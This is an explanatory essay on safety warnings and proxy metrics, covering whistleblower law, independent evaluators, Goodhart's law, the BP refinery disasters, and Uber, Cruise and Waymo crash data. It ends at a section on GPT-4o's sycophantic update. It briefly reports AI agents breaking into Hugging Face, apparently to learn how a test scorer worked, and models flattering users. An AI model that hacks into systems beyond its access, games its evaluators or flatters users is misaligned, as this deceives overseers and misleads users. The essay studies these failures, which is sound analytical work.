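The leaders do not publicly disagree with their staff about the risk. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for the whole industry to slow down, and OpenAI's Sam Altman backed limits on development. After Anthropic's stock market debut, Amodei promised not to speed up training or deployment until the company was confident enough that it could keep its models safe and under human control, according to The New Voice of Ukraine. Staff and leaders disagree about whether the leaders will act on those beliefs when a rival is about to release something better. Employees who have doubts need a way for their warnings to affect release decisions.

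### Channels for warnings

Lawmakers and companies have created several ways to protect or strengthen warnings, but the power to stop a release remains with the company's leaders rather than with employees or outside evaluators.

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and includes protections for whistleblowers. It forbids developers of frontier models to punish certain employees for reporting concerns to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting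 channel, send monthly updates to the employee who made the report, and share the reports with their officers and directors every quarter.

The quarterly reports could bring a warning to a company's top leaders. The Challenger engineers' objections never reached that level at NASA. If an employee sues over retaliation and shows that reporting a concern contributed to it, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway. But the protection covers only employees whose work concerns the risk of critical safety incidents, and an engineer on another team may be the first to see a problem. A tester worried about a chatbot's bad diving advice would also struggle to meet the threshold for protection.

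The law doesn't give employees a right to publish a warning, and it doesn't protect disclosures to journalists or outside evaluators. It probably wouldn't have protected the three OpenAI researchers for sharing information with METR. Starting in 2027, the attorney general must publish anonymized figures each year on the reports employees make.

**Limits on non-disparagement agreements.** In May 2024, Kelsey Piper revealed in Vox's *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t* that OpenAI had required departing employees to promise never to criticize it, or risk losing equity they had already earned. Kokotajlo had refused to sign. Altman then apologized, and OpenAI released former employees from the promise. Anthropic's policy now prohibits such clauses where they would keep people from raising safety concerns publicly.

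These limits mainly help people who have already left. Robinson's essay and the letter from the three researchers show that former OpenAI employees can now criticize the company openly, which is some evidence that the limits have had an effect. But they still have to keep its secrets. This may be one reason they often write about culture and seldom about particular test results, which would be more useful to an outsider judging a release.

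**METR's access at Anthropic.** In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had given six METR staff access much like that of its own employees. METR can publish its findings, and Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto a report. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and weaker rights to publish.

This arrangement avoids some of the risks of speaking up, because METR's staff do not depend on Anthropic for promotion. They can also look at internal use and the company's own controls. Anthropic compares them to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. The comparison overstates METR's power, since a bank examiner works for an authority that can order a bank to change, while METR can only report. Even the power to order changes does not ensure that problems are fixed. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March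 2023, it had 31 unresolved supervisory findings, according to the Federal Reserve's own review.

**OpenAI's embedded assessors.** *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), which OpenAI published in November, describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within a scope agreed with OpenAI. The assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. A delay matters most just before a launch, when a critical report could still influence the decision to release. The agreed scope could matter even more, since the terms of METR and Redwood's earlier inquiry excluded the decisions that had let the tests continue.

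Both arrangements are too new to have a track record. The best evidence that they have an effect would be a company changing a planned release's date or the product itself because an assessor objected beforehand. For now, the assessors depend on employees who are willing to show them where to look, and Korbak lost his job after doing that work.

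## Proxy metrics: how a safety number can improve while safety does not

Executives who receive a warning can often point to a reassuring number in response. In the invented company, the head of product answered two worried testers by citing a refusal rate of 99.4%. Makers of self-driving cars have reported the miles their cars cover between human interventions, chatbot companies look at users' ratings, and developers of frontier models publish scores on safety benchmarks. All of these are proxies for something harder to measure. Every measurement has some error, so a gap between proxy and target is normal. The gap becomes dangerous when people use the proxy to make choices, give rewards or train models, because the number can then rise for reasons unrelated to safety.

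### Goodhart's and Campbell's laws

The economist Charles Goodhart described the problem in 1975, in a paper on British monetary policy. He wrote that a statistical pattern "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes" (quoted in Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018, *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*). People now usually cite a broader version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

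The psychologist Donald Campbell made a similar point in the 1970s about statistics that governments use to make decisions. He argued that the more a number matters, the more people will try to corrupt it, and the more it will "distort and corrupt the social processes" that officials use it to monitor. This claim, known as Campbell's law, covers two kinds of harm. Some American police departments, under pressure to solve a larger share of crimes, delayed recording complaints until they had solved them, which made the statistic unreliable. Burglars could also get lighter sentences by confessing to more unsolved burglaries, including some they may not have committed, which damaged the justice system.

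Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four ways that optimizing a proxy can break its connection with the goal. They call them regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

### Choosing the best score

The regressional form of Goodhart's law can arise by chance alone, because anyone who selects for a high score also selects for lucky errors in the score. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. Taller players are better on average, but the tallest player is probably not the best.

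Suppose a company tests many versions of an assistant. Each version's score is *M* = *G* + *E*, where *G* is its true safety and *E* is an independent error, each measured from its average. If both follow a bell curve, the expected true safety of a version that scores *m* is *m* × var(*G*) / (var(*G*) + var(*E*)), where "var" is the variance, a measure of spread. If the two variances are equal, the expected true safety is half the score, so a version that scores 3 above average is expected to be only 1.5 above average in true safety. The other 1.5 is luck, perhaps because the test happened to include requests that this version handles well.

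Nobody has cheated, and the best-scoring version is still the best choice, since a version picked at random would be expected to be average. The mistake is to treat its score of 3 as its true safety. If both variances are 1 and the company requires a true safety of at least 2, this version appears to pass easily but has only about a 24% chance of meeting the standard.

*Embedded Agency* offers a remedy, "just use Bayes", which here means shrinking the score toward the average by the ratio in the formula. To do this, the company has to know how large the errors are. It can learn something about their size by retesting the winner on fresh questions, where the score should fall to about 1.5. But a retest will not expose an error that recurs every time, such as the lack of long jobs in the invented company's refusal test.

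*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) studies the same model with other kinds of error. When the errors are normally distributed, the effect is weak, and a higher score still means higher expected safety. If extreme errors are much more common than extreme levels of true safety, the highest scores come mainly from errors, and among those scores, a higher one can mean lower safety. A bug that awarded full marks whenever the scoring program failed to read an answer could have this effect, which would make a record score a reason to inspect the test.

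### When the proxy stops tracking the goal

In the extremal form, optimizing the proxy pushes it into a range where its old relationship to the goal no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant describe a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was built for, which are the winds that do the most damage. Something similar could happen with refusal rates. Among assistants that refuse between 60% and 95% of dangerous requests, a higher rate may well mean a safer product. But if a company pushes its assistant to 99.9%, the assistant might also refuse so many harmless requests that customers switch to an unprotected one.

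The causal form occurs when people raise the proxy in a way that doesn't affect the goal. Suppose that well-managed factories hold more safety meetings and have fewer accidents. If headquarters orders badly managed factories to hold more meetings, they will hold more, but their managers will be no better. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of optimizing language models against an automatic scorer, gives a similar example. If informative answers tend to be long, the scorer may learn to favor length, and choosing the highest-scoring answers then yields longer answers that are no better.

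In the adversarial form, someone with different goals manipulates the metric. In a famous story that may not be true, British officials in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras, so people bred cobras to collect it. Workers may likewise leave injuries unreported if their factory pays teams a bonus for months without injuries. The models in the 2022 scaling study were too weak to manipulate their scorer deliberately, but the paper warned that later models might. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, apparently to learn how a test's scorer worked.

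### Mistaking the measure for the goal

Even when nobody manipulates a number, people can forget that it is only a proxy. *Lost in Translation* (Choi, Hecht and Tayler, 2012) uses the term "surrogation" for managers' tendency to act as though a measure were the thing it represents. A head of product who did this would see a refusal rate of 99.4% and consider the question of safety answered, without asking what that rough measure of safety left out.

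The three accounting researchers drew on a psychological theory called attribute substitution, in which people faced with a hard question answer an easier one without noticing. They predicted that pay would make surrogation worse, and ran two experiments on how managers' pay affects their use of performance measures. Surrogation was strongest when pay depended on a single measure of a strategic goal, and weaker when it depended on several measures of the same goal. The experiments concerned business strategy, so they are only indirect evidence about safety. They do suggest that using several imperfect measures is an easy precaution, because it helps people remember that none of the measures is the goal.

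### The Texas City explosion

On March 23, 2005, workers at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, restarted a 170-foot distillation tower after maintenance. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's 2007 report describes what followed. For more than three hours, the workers pumped flammable liquid into the tower without letting any out. At 1:04 p.m., the liquid was 158 feet high, but the control system showed 7.9 feet. The level gauge covered only the lowest part of the tower and gave a false reading once the liquid rose above it.

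The liquid overflowed into a pipe, forced open the relief valves and shot out of a stack that released it into the open air instead of burning it safely in a flare. It formed a vapor cloud, which an idling pickup truck probably ignited. The explosion killed 15 contractors and injured another 180 people. The contractors had been working in and around temporary trailers, some as close as 121 feet to the base of the stack.

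In July 2004, the refinery's managers told the head of BP's refining and marketing business that their recordable injury rate was the "best ever". A contractor had fallen to his death there two months earlier, and two more workers died that September. On March 17, 2005, six days before the explosion, the head of the refinery told supervisors that safety performance so far that year "may be the best ever". He thanked them for safety efforts that had persuaded a BP vice president to raise everyone's bonus.

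The staff were far less confident. The Telos Group, a consulting firm, surveyed 1,080 employees and interviewed 112, and in January 2005 it reported "an exceptional degree of fear of catastrophic incidents". Workers thought their managers worried too much about seat belts and too little about explosions. The refinery's 2005 business plan warned that the refinery would probably "kill someone in the next 12-18 months".

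In February, local managers told two BP vice presidents about the main survey findings, the 2004 deaths and the poor condition of the equipment. BP had recently ordered a 25% cut in the refinery's capital budget, and the head of the refinery had won back less than half of the money. Executives dismissed the warnings. According to BP's vice president for health, safety and environment in refining, they considered intervening further but did not, because injury rates, a proxy for safety, had improved.

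BP then appointed an outside panel under James Baker, a former secretary of state. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), usually called the Baker Panel, concluded that BP had mistaken falling injury rates for evidence that it was controlling the risk of explosions, which created "a false sense of confidence".

That sounds like surrogation, but the Telos consultants offered a less innocent explanation. Managers were judged on injuries during their own time in the job, while the consequences of neglected equipment might come "on someone else's watch". Even a manager who understood the difference still had a reason to work on injuries first. Both explanations fit the refinery, but surrogation fits BP's senior executives better, because a disaster that cost the company more than $1.5 billion was not in their interest.

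### Why injury counts missed the danger

Personal safety means preventing everyday injuries from falls, dropped tools or vehicles, while process safety means preventing rare large accidents such as fires, explosions and toxic releases. These injuries and accidents have different causes and remedies. In a comparison for a public hearing, the U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2012) listed protective equipment and training among the ways to prevent personal injuries, and plant design and sound equipment among the ways to maintain process safety. A company can therefore greatly improve one kind of safety while the other gets worse.

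Because explosions are rare, injury counts are even less informative about them. A plant might have 20 minor injuries a year and a 2% annual chance of an explosion. If its managers halve the injuries while worn-out pipes double the chance of an explosion to 4%, the plant will still have a 96% chance of getting through a given year without one. In such a year, its safety record will appear to have improved by half.

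BP had already received this lesson. After three incidents at its complex in Grangemouth, Scotland, in 2000, British regulators told the company that it needed separate indicators for major accidents. In 2003, BP decided to monitor two of them, overdue inspections and "losses of containment", meaning leaks and spills of hazardous material. The figures for Texas City were available before the explosion:

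| Indicator at Texas City | 2002 | 2003 | 2004 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losses of containment | 399 | 493 | 607 |
| Overdue inspections | 2,105 | 1,641 | 1,788 |
| Process safety action items closed (target 90%) | 95% | not given | 79% |

The leak count, which rose by 52% in two years, was the clearest of these signals, because a refinery fire usually starts with something escaping from a pipe or vessel. Overdue inspections are harder to interpret, because the total had fallen from 8,050 in 2000, but the number of storage tanks overdue for inspection rose from 9 in 2003 to 342 in 2004.

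Near misses involving the same tower would have been even more useful. In the five years before the explosion, the liquid rose above the gauge's range in more than three-quarters of the tower's startups, and in nearly half it stayed there for over an hour. Operators did not report this, and managers did not review the computer records that showed it. The stack and its drum had been involved in eight earlier incidents, but BP investigated only two of them as safety incidents.

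Little of this was prominent in the reports that senior people read. BP's 2005 annual safety report to a committee of its board tracked six main figures, three for deaths and injuries and one each for uncontrolled releases, greenhouse gases and fines. BP also combined figures from its refineries as they moved up the hierarchy, so the average could hide a bad figure from one refinery. In June 2005, three months after the explosion, a BP paper on its "Safety Story" still relied on injury and fatality rates and gave no historical figures for process safety.

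BP's practice was common in the industry. The Baker Panel noted that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal regulator, required companies to record only injury rates. OSHA also concentrated its inspections on workplaces with high injury rates, so a refinery with few injuries was less likely to get a thorough inspection.

The Texas City figures did not make the explosion predictable. BP's Toledo refinery had 99 leaks in 2005, more than five times as many as the next-highest of the other three refineries, but had no comparable disaster that year. Still, the Texas City leak counts were on file before March 2005, and they contradicted the reassuring injury rate. Hindsight bias can't explain why executives who saw both kinds of evidence based their decisions on the injury rate.

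### Deepwater Horizon

Five years later, on April 20, 2010, gas and oil surged out of BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico and exploded on the Deepwater Horizon, a rig owned by the contractor Transocean. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2016), the accident killed 11 people and injured 17. It also caused the largest spill in the history of offshore drilling.

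The lesson of Texas City had not spread widely by the time of the accident. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board had recommended wider use of process safety indicators in 2007. Its *At the Time of 2010 Gulf Blowout, Transocean, BP, Industry Associations* (2012) reported that BP, Transocean, trade associations and American regulators had still judged offshore safety largely by personal injuries and deaths.

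A document that BP and Transocean wrote before the accident to reconcile their safety rules supports this finding. It covered only six personal safety matters, such as the height at which workers needed fall protection. EHS Today's *A Better Process Safety Management System Might Have Revealed Deepwater Horizon Deficiencies* reports that it did not address loss of well control.

Transocean also had a near miss in December 2009, when oil and gas flowed up a well onto one of its rigs in the North Sea, according to the Los Angeles Times' *BP, Transocean faulted over preventive efforts in gulf spill* (2012). An injury count would leave out such an event if nobody was hurt, even though the event was very similar to what happened at Macondo four months later. When the investigators presented their findings, Transocean said it was "gratified" that they had recognized its commitment to personal safety.

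The comparison is limited because drilling and refining are different businesses, with different managers and regulators. The investigators also reported progress in American refineries and chemical plants. Their agency's conclusion is not fully independent, because it had recommended the new indicators before judging whether their absence mattered. The evidence suggests that companies learned the lesson about refineries but did not apply it to drilling rigs, where the same confusion was possible.

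Of the 26 recommendations the U.S. Chemical Safety Board (CSB) made after the Texas City refinery disaster, 25 had been successfully closed by 2025, according to AIHA's *On 20th Anniversary of Fatal Refinery Disaster, CSB Reflects on Lessons Learned* (2025). That is encouraging, but the number of closed recommendations is also a proxy for plant safety.

### When a flawed number is better than none

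Defenders of measurement can reply that unaided judgment is biased too. Experts have favorite worries, managers trust the people they like, and feelings are hard to check. Before the Challenger launch, even a crude count of flights with and without O-ring damage at each temperature would have strengthened the engineers' case for delay.

Numbers also help to hold people to their promises. At Texas City, the share of process safety tasks that staff closed fell from 95% to 79% after the company removed that figure from its bonus formula in 2003. The refinery's process safety manager linked the drop to the change. If he was right, tying bonuses to a flawed measure had protected some useful work. But the refinery also had a habit of ticking boxes. Before the explosion, staff had checked off critical steps in the startup procedure without completing them, so a high closure rate did not guarantee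 that anyone had done the work properly.

A flawed number is better than none if it changes as the danger changes and people allow for its errors, but a number that measures a different danger can be worse than having none. BP's executives had considered intervening at Texas City, and they might have done so if they had not had the injury rate.

A company can also combine scores with judgment. In the earlier example, suppose that experienced testers also estimate each version's safety, with errors as large as the score's but independent of them. The best estimate of true safety is then one-third of the sum of the two. A score of 3 alone gives an estimate of 1.5. If the testers also say 3, the estimate rises to 2. If they consider the version average, it falls to 1. If they put it 3 below average, it falls to zero, so the version no longer appears safer than average, even though the testers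 are no more accurate than the test. If the testers are consistently too pessimistic, the company can correct for that, provided it keeps a record of their past estimates.

Several checks can reveal when a proxy has stopped tracking safety. British regulators recommend "dual assurance", which pairs leading indicators, such as overdue inspections, with lagging ones, such as leaks. If inspections are on schedule but leaks are increasing, the inspections are probably missing something. Outsiders should also verify the figures. BP's Cherry Point refinery reported almost no overdue inspections, but the Baker Panel's consultants found several overdue vessels and numerous overdue pipes.

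Companies also need to protect the people who supply the data. According to the 2005 plan at Texas City, the site was "not reporting all incidents in fear of consequences". At such a site, a fall in reported incidents may mean only that people have become more afraid to report them, and a rise in reported near misses can be a good sign.

Finally, someone has to decide in advance which result would require action. BP counted its leaks but had no rule requiring it to stop anything when the count rose. If the company had required an outside review whenever leaks rose by more than 20% in a year, Texas City would have had one after 2003 and another after 2004. Choosing 20% is easy now that the figures are known, but any reasonable limit written down beforehand would have required managers to explain the increase.

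## Self-driving cars: counting miles, interventions and crashes

Car crashes are common enough, unlike refinery explosions, that a company with a large fleet of self-driving cars can eventually compare its crash rate with that of human drivers. A company that is still testing has too few miles for this comparison, so it relies on proxies, such as how far its cars have driven and how often a human had to take over.

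### Miles and interventions

Total mileage measures experience, but the value of that experience depends on where the cars drive and what the company does with it. By March 2018, test cars from Uber, the ride-hailing company, had driven an 11.2-mile loop in Tempe, Arizona, about 50,000 times, or roughly 560,000 miles if every trip covered the whole loop. The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, examined the program after a fatal crash on that route. It reported in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) that Uber's human operators often met pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, but the software made no allowance for them.

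A disengagement occurs when a test car stops driving itself, either because the operator takes over or because the software hands back control. California has collected yearly disengagement reports from companies that test there. The average number of miles per disengagement depends heavily on the choice of roads, so it is harder to compare than it looks. Suppose a car disengages once every 500 miles downtown and once every 5,000 miles on quiet roads. If it drives 10,000 miles, half of them downtown, it averages about 900 miles per disengagement. If the company cuts the downtown share to a tenth, the average rises to about 2,600 miles, although the car has not improved.

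The number of miles per intervention also depends on the operators. Uber expected them to intervene in an emergency only if a collision was imminent, not just because the software had misidentified something. Such a rule raises the figure, as does an operator who isn't watching. In the 19 minutes before the fatal crash, Uber's car drove without an intervention while its operator repeatedly looked down toward her phone, and those miles would have improved the average.

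The NTSB cites research showing that people become worse at noticing an automated system's failures when failures are rare. The operator may therefore become a less reliable safeguard as the car improves.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of March 18, 2018, one of Uber's modified Volvo SUVs hit and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe. The NTSB used the car's data to reconstruct the last seconds before the crash. The car had radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light.

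| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 | Radar detected the woman, and the software classified her as a vehicle outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | 45 | Lidar detected her as an unknown object, which the software assumed was standing still |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | 45 | The classification switched between "vehicle" and "other" several times |
| 2.6 | 45 | The software classified her as a bicycle, still outside the car's path |
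| 1.5 | 44 | The software classified her as an unknown object partly in the car's lane and planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | 43 | The software classified her as a bicycle directly in the car's path, and a one-second delay began |
| 0.2 | 41 | The delay ended, an alarm sounded and the software planned a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39 | The operator turned the steering wheel |

Each time the classification changed, the software ignored where the object had been. So it treated a woman walking across the road as a series of new objects, each either standing still or moving along the next lane.

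Uber had built in the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason. During the delay, the software checked the hazard and the operator had a chance to take over, but the car did not alert her. After the delay, the car would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it slowed gradually, even though harder braking would have softened the impact.

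The NTSB accepted that a brief delay might be technically reasonable in an experimental system. But the delay was dangerous because it left the emergency to the operator, and Uber had already weakened the other safeguards. The Volvo came with its own automatic emergency braking, which Uber's system switched off because the two systems' radars could interfere and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements. Its braking system avoided her in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, but an independent test on a closed course also found that the standard car would have avoided the collision or slowed substantially.

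Uber had also cut the number of operators in each test car from two to one in the fall of 2017. Previously, one operator watched the road while the other recorded unusual events on a laptop. The remaining operator did both jobs, using a simplified tablet. The change let Uber put more test cars on the road, which would have helped it accumulate miles faster. But it also removed the colleague who might have noticed a hazard or an inattentive driver.

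The operator's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She was looking down for about a third of the time the car was moving, and looked up about one second before the impact. An attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to start responding. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause of the crash. Its contributing causes included Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and failure to guard against their inattention, all of which it attributed to an "inadequate safety culture". It also cited Arizona's weak oversight and the pedestrian's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs.

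At the time, Uber's self-driving unit had more than 1,000 employees but no safety division, no formal safety plan and no dedicated safety manager. Cameras recorded the operators, but supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings. Between April 2017 and February 2018, they still found 18 operators who had broken the ban on phones, and dismissed nine of them. The operator in the fatal crash had a clean record and had received an award for her performance in late 2017. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed recordings of her, so her clean record was weak evidence of how she drove.

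### Robbie Miller's email

Robbie Miller, a manager in the group that ran Uber's tests, had warned executives about the operators five days before the crash. His March 13 email went to Eric Meyhofer, the head of the self-driving unit, and six other executives and lawyers. The Information's *How an Uber Whistleblower Tried to Stop Self-Driving Car Disaster* (2018) published the email that December. Miller wrote that the cars were "routinely in accidents resulting in damage", usually because of the operator or the technology. He complained that the company had failed to train some operators properly and had kept others despite repeated mistakes.

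Miller also wrote in the email that "a car was damaged nearly every other day in February", according to SiliconANGLE's *Email reveals Uber execs were aware of safety issues before fatal crash* (2018). Computing's *Uber manager raised concerns about self-driving vehicle programme* reported that he complained Uber had not properly investigated near misses. Leftlane News' *Uber manager warned top brass of safety problems days before fatal accident* (2018) reported that he proposed putting a second operator back in each car. Fortune (2018) noted that The Information checked his claims with current and former employees, but these are press reports rather than findings of an official investigation.

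Damage every other day would mean about 14 cases in one month. Uber's records, which the NTSB examined, list only 37 other crashes and incidents between September 2016 and March 2018. Both figures could be right, because the records cover only cars that were driving themselves, while Miller also blamed the human operators. In 33 of the 37 cases, another vehicle hit Uber's car. Someone counting only the crashes in which Uber's car struck something would have found two in about a year and a half, and might have thought the program was going well. But 25 of the 33 were rear-end collisions. Some may have happened because the test cars braked unexpectedly, and a count by fault would not show that.

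Miller's email was a dismissed warning, since the tests continued. The executives may have intended to respond, and five days, including a weekend, is a short time to reorganize a program. But they could have acted before finishing an investigation. Uber employed 254 operators in Tempe for 40 cars, so it could have run fewer cars with two people in each while it looked into his complaints. It could also have started reviewing its existing camera recordings the same day.

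The NTSB's findings support Miller on supervising operators and on the value of having a second operator. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car, monitored the driver's attention in real time, kept Volvo's emergency braking on and removed the one-second delay. Uber told the NTSB that removing the delay had not increased false alarms, although it was now testing at no more than 25 mph, down from 45. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, the new software braked more than four seconds before the moment of the actual impact and avoided the woman.

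### Cruise's safety comparisons

Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, operated driverless taxis in San Francisco. After its first million driverless miles, it reported 54% fewer collisions than human drivers, 92% fewer in which its car was the "primary contributor", and 73% fewer with a meaningful risk of injury. Researchers at the University of Michigan then helped it build a better benchmark from 5.6 million miles of human ride-hail driving. Cruise's *Two-year study focuses on driving behavior of ridehail drivers in San Francisco* (2023) announced the new results on September 27. Self Drive News reported that the three reductions were now 65%, 94% and 74%, and that the study excluded roads with speed limits above 35 mph.

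Five days later, a Nissan with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her in front of a Cruise car. The Cruise car braked hard but hit her. Its software misclassified the impact as a side collision, so the car tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. This was the first pedestrian injury involving a Cruise car in more than five million miles of driving.

Cruise's statistics were poorly suited to a crash like this. The Nissan caused the first collision, so a count of crashes in which Cruise was the primary contributor might have left this one out. A count of all collisions would have included it, but only as a single event. Neither count would have shown the most alarming thing the Cruise car did, which was to start moving again with a person underneath.

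Cruise's leaders concentrated on the same question of fault that night, according to the law firm Cruise and GM hired to investigate, Quinn Emanuel, whose report Cruise (2024) made public. Early news stories blamed the Cruise car and omitted the Nissan, and executives were determined to correct them. At 3:45 a.m., an engineer told colleagues that the car had moved after the impact. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before Cruise met regulators later that morning, and some called it "the biggest issue" while preparing for the meeting.

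In those meetings, Cruise's representatives planned to show a full video of the crash and "let the video speak for itself". Internet problems probably prevented the officials in three meetings from seeing it clearly, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging. Some employees worried afterward that regulators had not understood, but nobody corrected the omission. Cruise's first two written reports to the federal road safety regulator also left out the dragging. Journalists saw only a shorter video that stopped before the Cruise car hit the woman. California suspended Cruise's driverless permit on October 24, and Cruise later recalled 950 vehicles.

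Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude toward regulators, but concluded that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead them. The firm reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors, so its account of who knew about the dragging is well supported. Its conclusion about intent is weaker, because Cruise and GM were its clients and it did not interview the regulators. The firm did not assess whether Cruise's cars were safe. By January 2024, the Justice Department had opened an investigation, according to Smart Cities Dive. That November, Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report about the crash, and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

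### Waymo's crash rates

Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project, has driven far enough to replace most of these proxies with counts of actual harm. Waymo (2023) reported 0.41 injury crashes per million miles over 7.1 million driverless miles, compared with 2.78 for human drivers. Its researchers published that comparison and a later one, covering 56.7 million miles, in a peer-reviewed journal. Waymo now publishes regular updates using the same methods. The latest covers 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026.

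| Outcome | Crashes involving Waymo cars | Crashes expected with human drivers | Reduction | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |

The counts are calculated from the percentages and differences that Waymo publishes. The intervals, calculated from those counts, account for random variation in the number of Waymo's crashes but treat the human figures as exact. Even the least favorable end of each interval is a large improvement.

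Waymo includes every crash in which its car hit something or was hit, whoever was at fault, and counts injuries to anyone involved. Under these rules, the Cruise crash would have counted as a serious-injury crash. Waymo also publishes an identifier for each crash so outsiders can check its counts against reports to the federal regulator.

The reduction varies by type of crash. Waymo cars were in 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with an expected 404, but in 88 rear-end injury crashes, compared with an expected 169. One likely reason is that a self-driving car can avoid running a red light but has less control over whether another driver hits it from behind.

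The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group that insurers fund, also found that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers. Over about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, the cars had 68% fewer crashes of the kind people usually report to the police and 81% fewer injury crashes (*Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026). The researchers used Waymo's mileage, since no other source exists, but judged for themselves which crashes counted.

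### Limits of the comparison

Companies and human drivers report crashes under different rules. Until a change in 2025, a company had to file a report if a driverless car scraped its underside while entering a parking lot, which few people would call the police about. IIHS examined 736 public-road crashes involving self-driving cars and judged only 22% serious enough for a person to have reported. A raw count would therefore make driverless cars look much worse than they are.

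Waymo adjusts the human injury crash rate upward by assuming that the police never hear about 32% of injury crashes. The assumption comes from national data and may not fit every city. But without it, the reduction in injury crashes would fall only from 82% to about 74%, so most of the reduction doesn't depend on the adjustment.

The choice of roads has a larger effect. The human benchmark for injury crashes is 6.71 per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. Waymo weights its benchmark toward the parts of each city where its cars drive most, which are often busier and more dangerous. This adjustment is reasonable, but it makes the result depend on a statistical model. In San Francisco, Waymo reports a 90% reduction in injury crashes, while IIHS found 35% fewer police-reportable crashes. The two figures cover different outcomes and periods, which may explain much of the gap, but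 Waymo's adjustment may also contribute. Still, Waymo's San Francisco rate of 0.67 is about a third of even the Phoenix benchmark.

In Austin, where the sample was small, IIHS also found a crash rate 4% higher than human drivers'. Waymo's newer figures show 84% fewer injury crashes there. The earlier result is a reason not to draw conclusions about a new city from a few months of driving.

Waymo's comparison excludes freeways and covers cities that get little snow, so it doesn't show how the cars would perform on freeways or in snow. The human benchmark includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, which makes it the right comparison for estimating how Waymo changes the number of injuries on the road today. But it doesn't establish that the car is safer than a sober, attentive driver.

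Waymo also says it has not driven enough miles to compare deaths separately. If human drivers have about one fatal crash per 100 million miles, they would have only two or three over the total distance Waymo has driven, so even a record of no fatal crashes could be partly luck.

The totals combine many versions of the software. The long record makes the average crash rate precise, but it also means the average changes little when a new danger appears. Suppose a faulty update doubled the rate of injury crashes for 5 million miles, which Waymo's fleet could drive within weeks. The update would cause three or four extra crashes, but the overall rate would rise only from 0.67 to 0.69 per million miles.

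Crash statistics leave out dangerous driving that does not cause a crash. A car that passes a stopped school bus when no child is crossing adds to the miles driven without a crash. In 2025, federal regulators began investigating Waymo cars that had passed stopped school buses, and Waymo recalled its software that December.

### What makes a crash metric informative

A crash rate is most useful when it measures harm to people, includes every crash regardless of fault, and is compared with the rate for human drivers in similar places. Injury crashes are a good compromise because companies and drivers report minor scrapes too differently to compare, and deaths are too rare. Waymo's figures meet these conditions well enough to support the claim that its cars have been in far fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been on similar city streets.

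To calculate a crash rate, outsiders also need the number of miles driven. IIHS counted 50 police-reportable crashes involving Cruise vehicles and ten involving Zoox, another robotaxi company, but could not calculate a rate for either because only Waymo's mileage was available. Federal rules require companies to report crashes but not miles. A company can therefore publish a favorable comparison that nobody else can repeat, or withhold an unfavorable one.

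To detect a faulty update, a company could report results separately for recent software and for each new type of road, and decide in advance what increase in the crash rate would make it withdraw a version. These figures would be less precise than the total, so the company might have to act on a rise that turned out to be chance. Waymo assesses each new version before releasing it, and uses crash data to check whether those assessments were sound rather than to decide on release.

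Uber could not have waited for a reliable crash rate in 2018 without putting the people of Tempe at risk while it collected the data. At that stage, near misses and recordings of inattentive operators were more useful evidence than miles driven. Miller had complained that Uber was not investigating the near misses.

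## The GPT-4o update of April 2025: user approval against expert judgment

Chatbot companies get feedback much faster than makers of self-driving cars do. In April 2025, about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, and OpenAI could learn within days which of two versions of a model they preferred. But people can prefer answers that harm them. Late that month, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. Test users had liked the update, but some expert testers had not. OpenAI withdrew it within days because it was sycophantic, meaning that it tended to tell users what they wanted to hear.

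### Approval as a training reward

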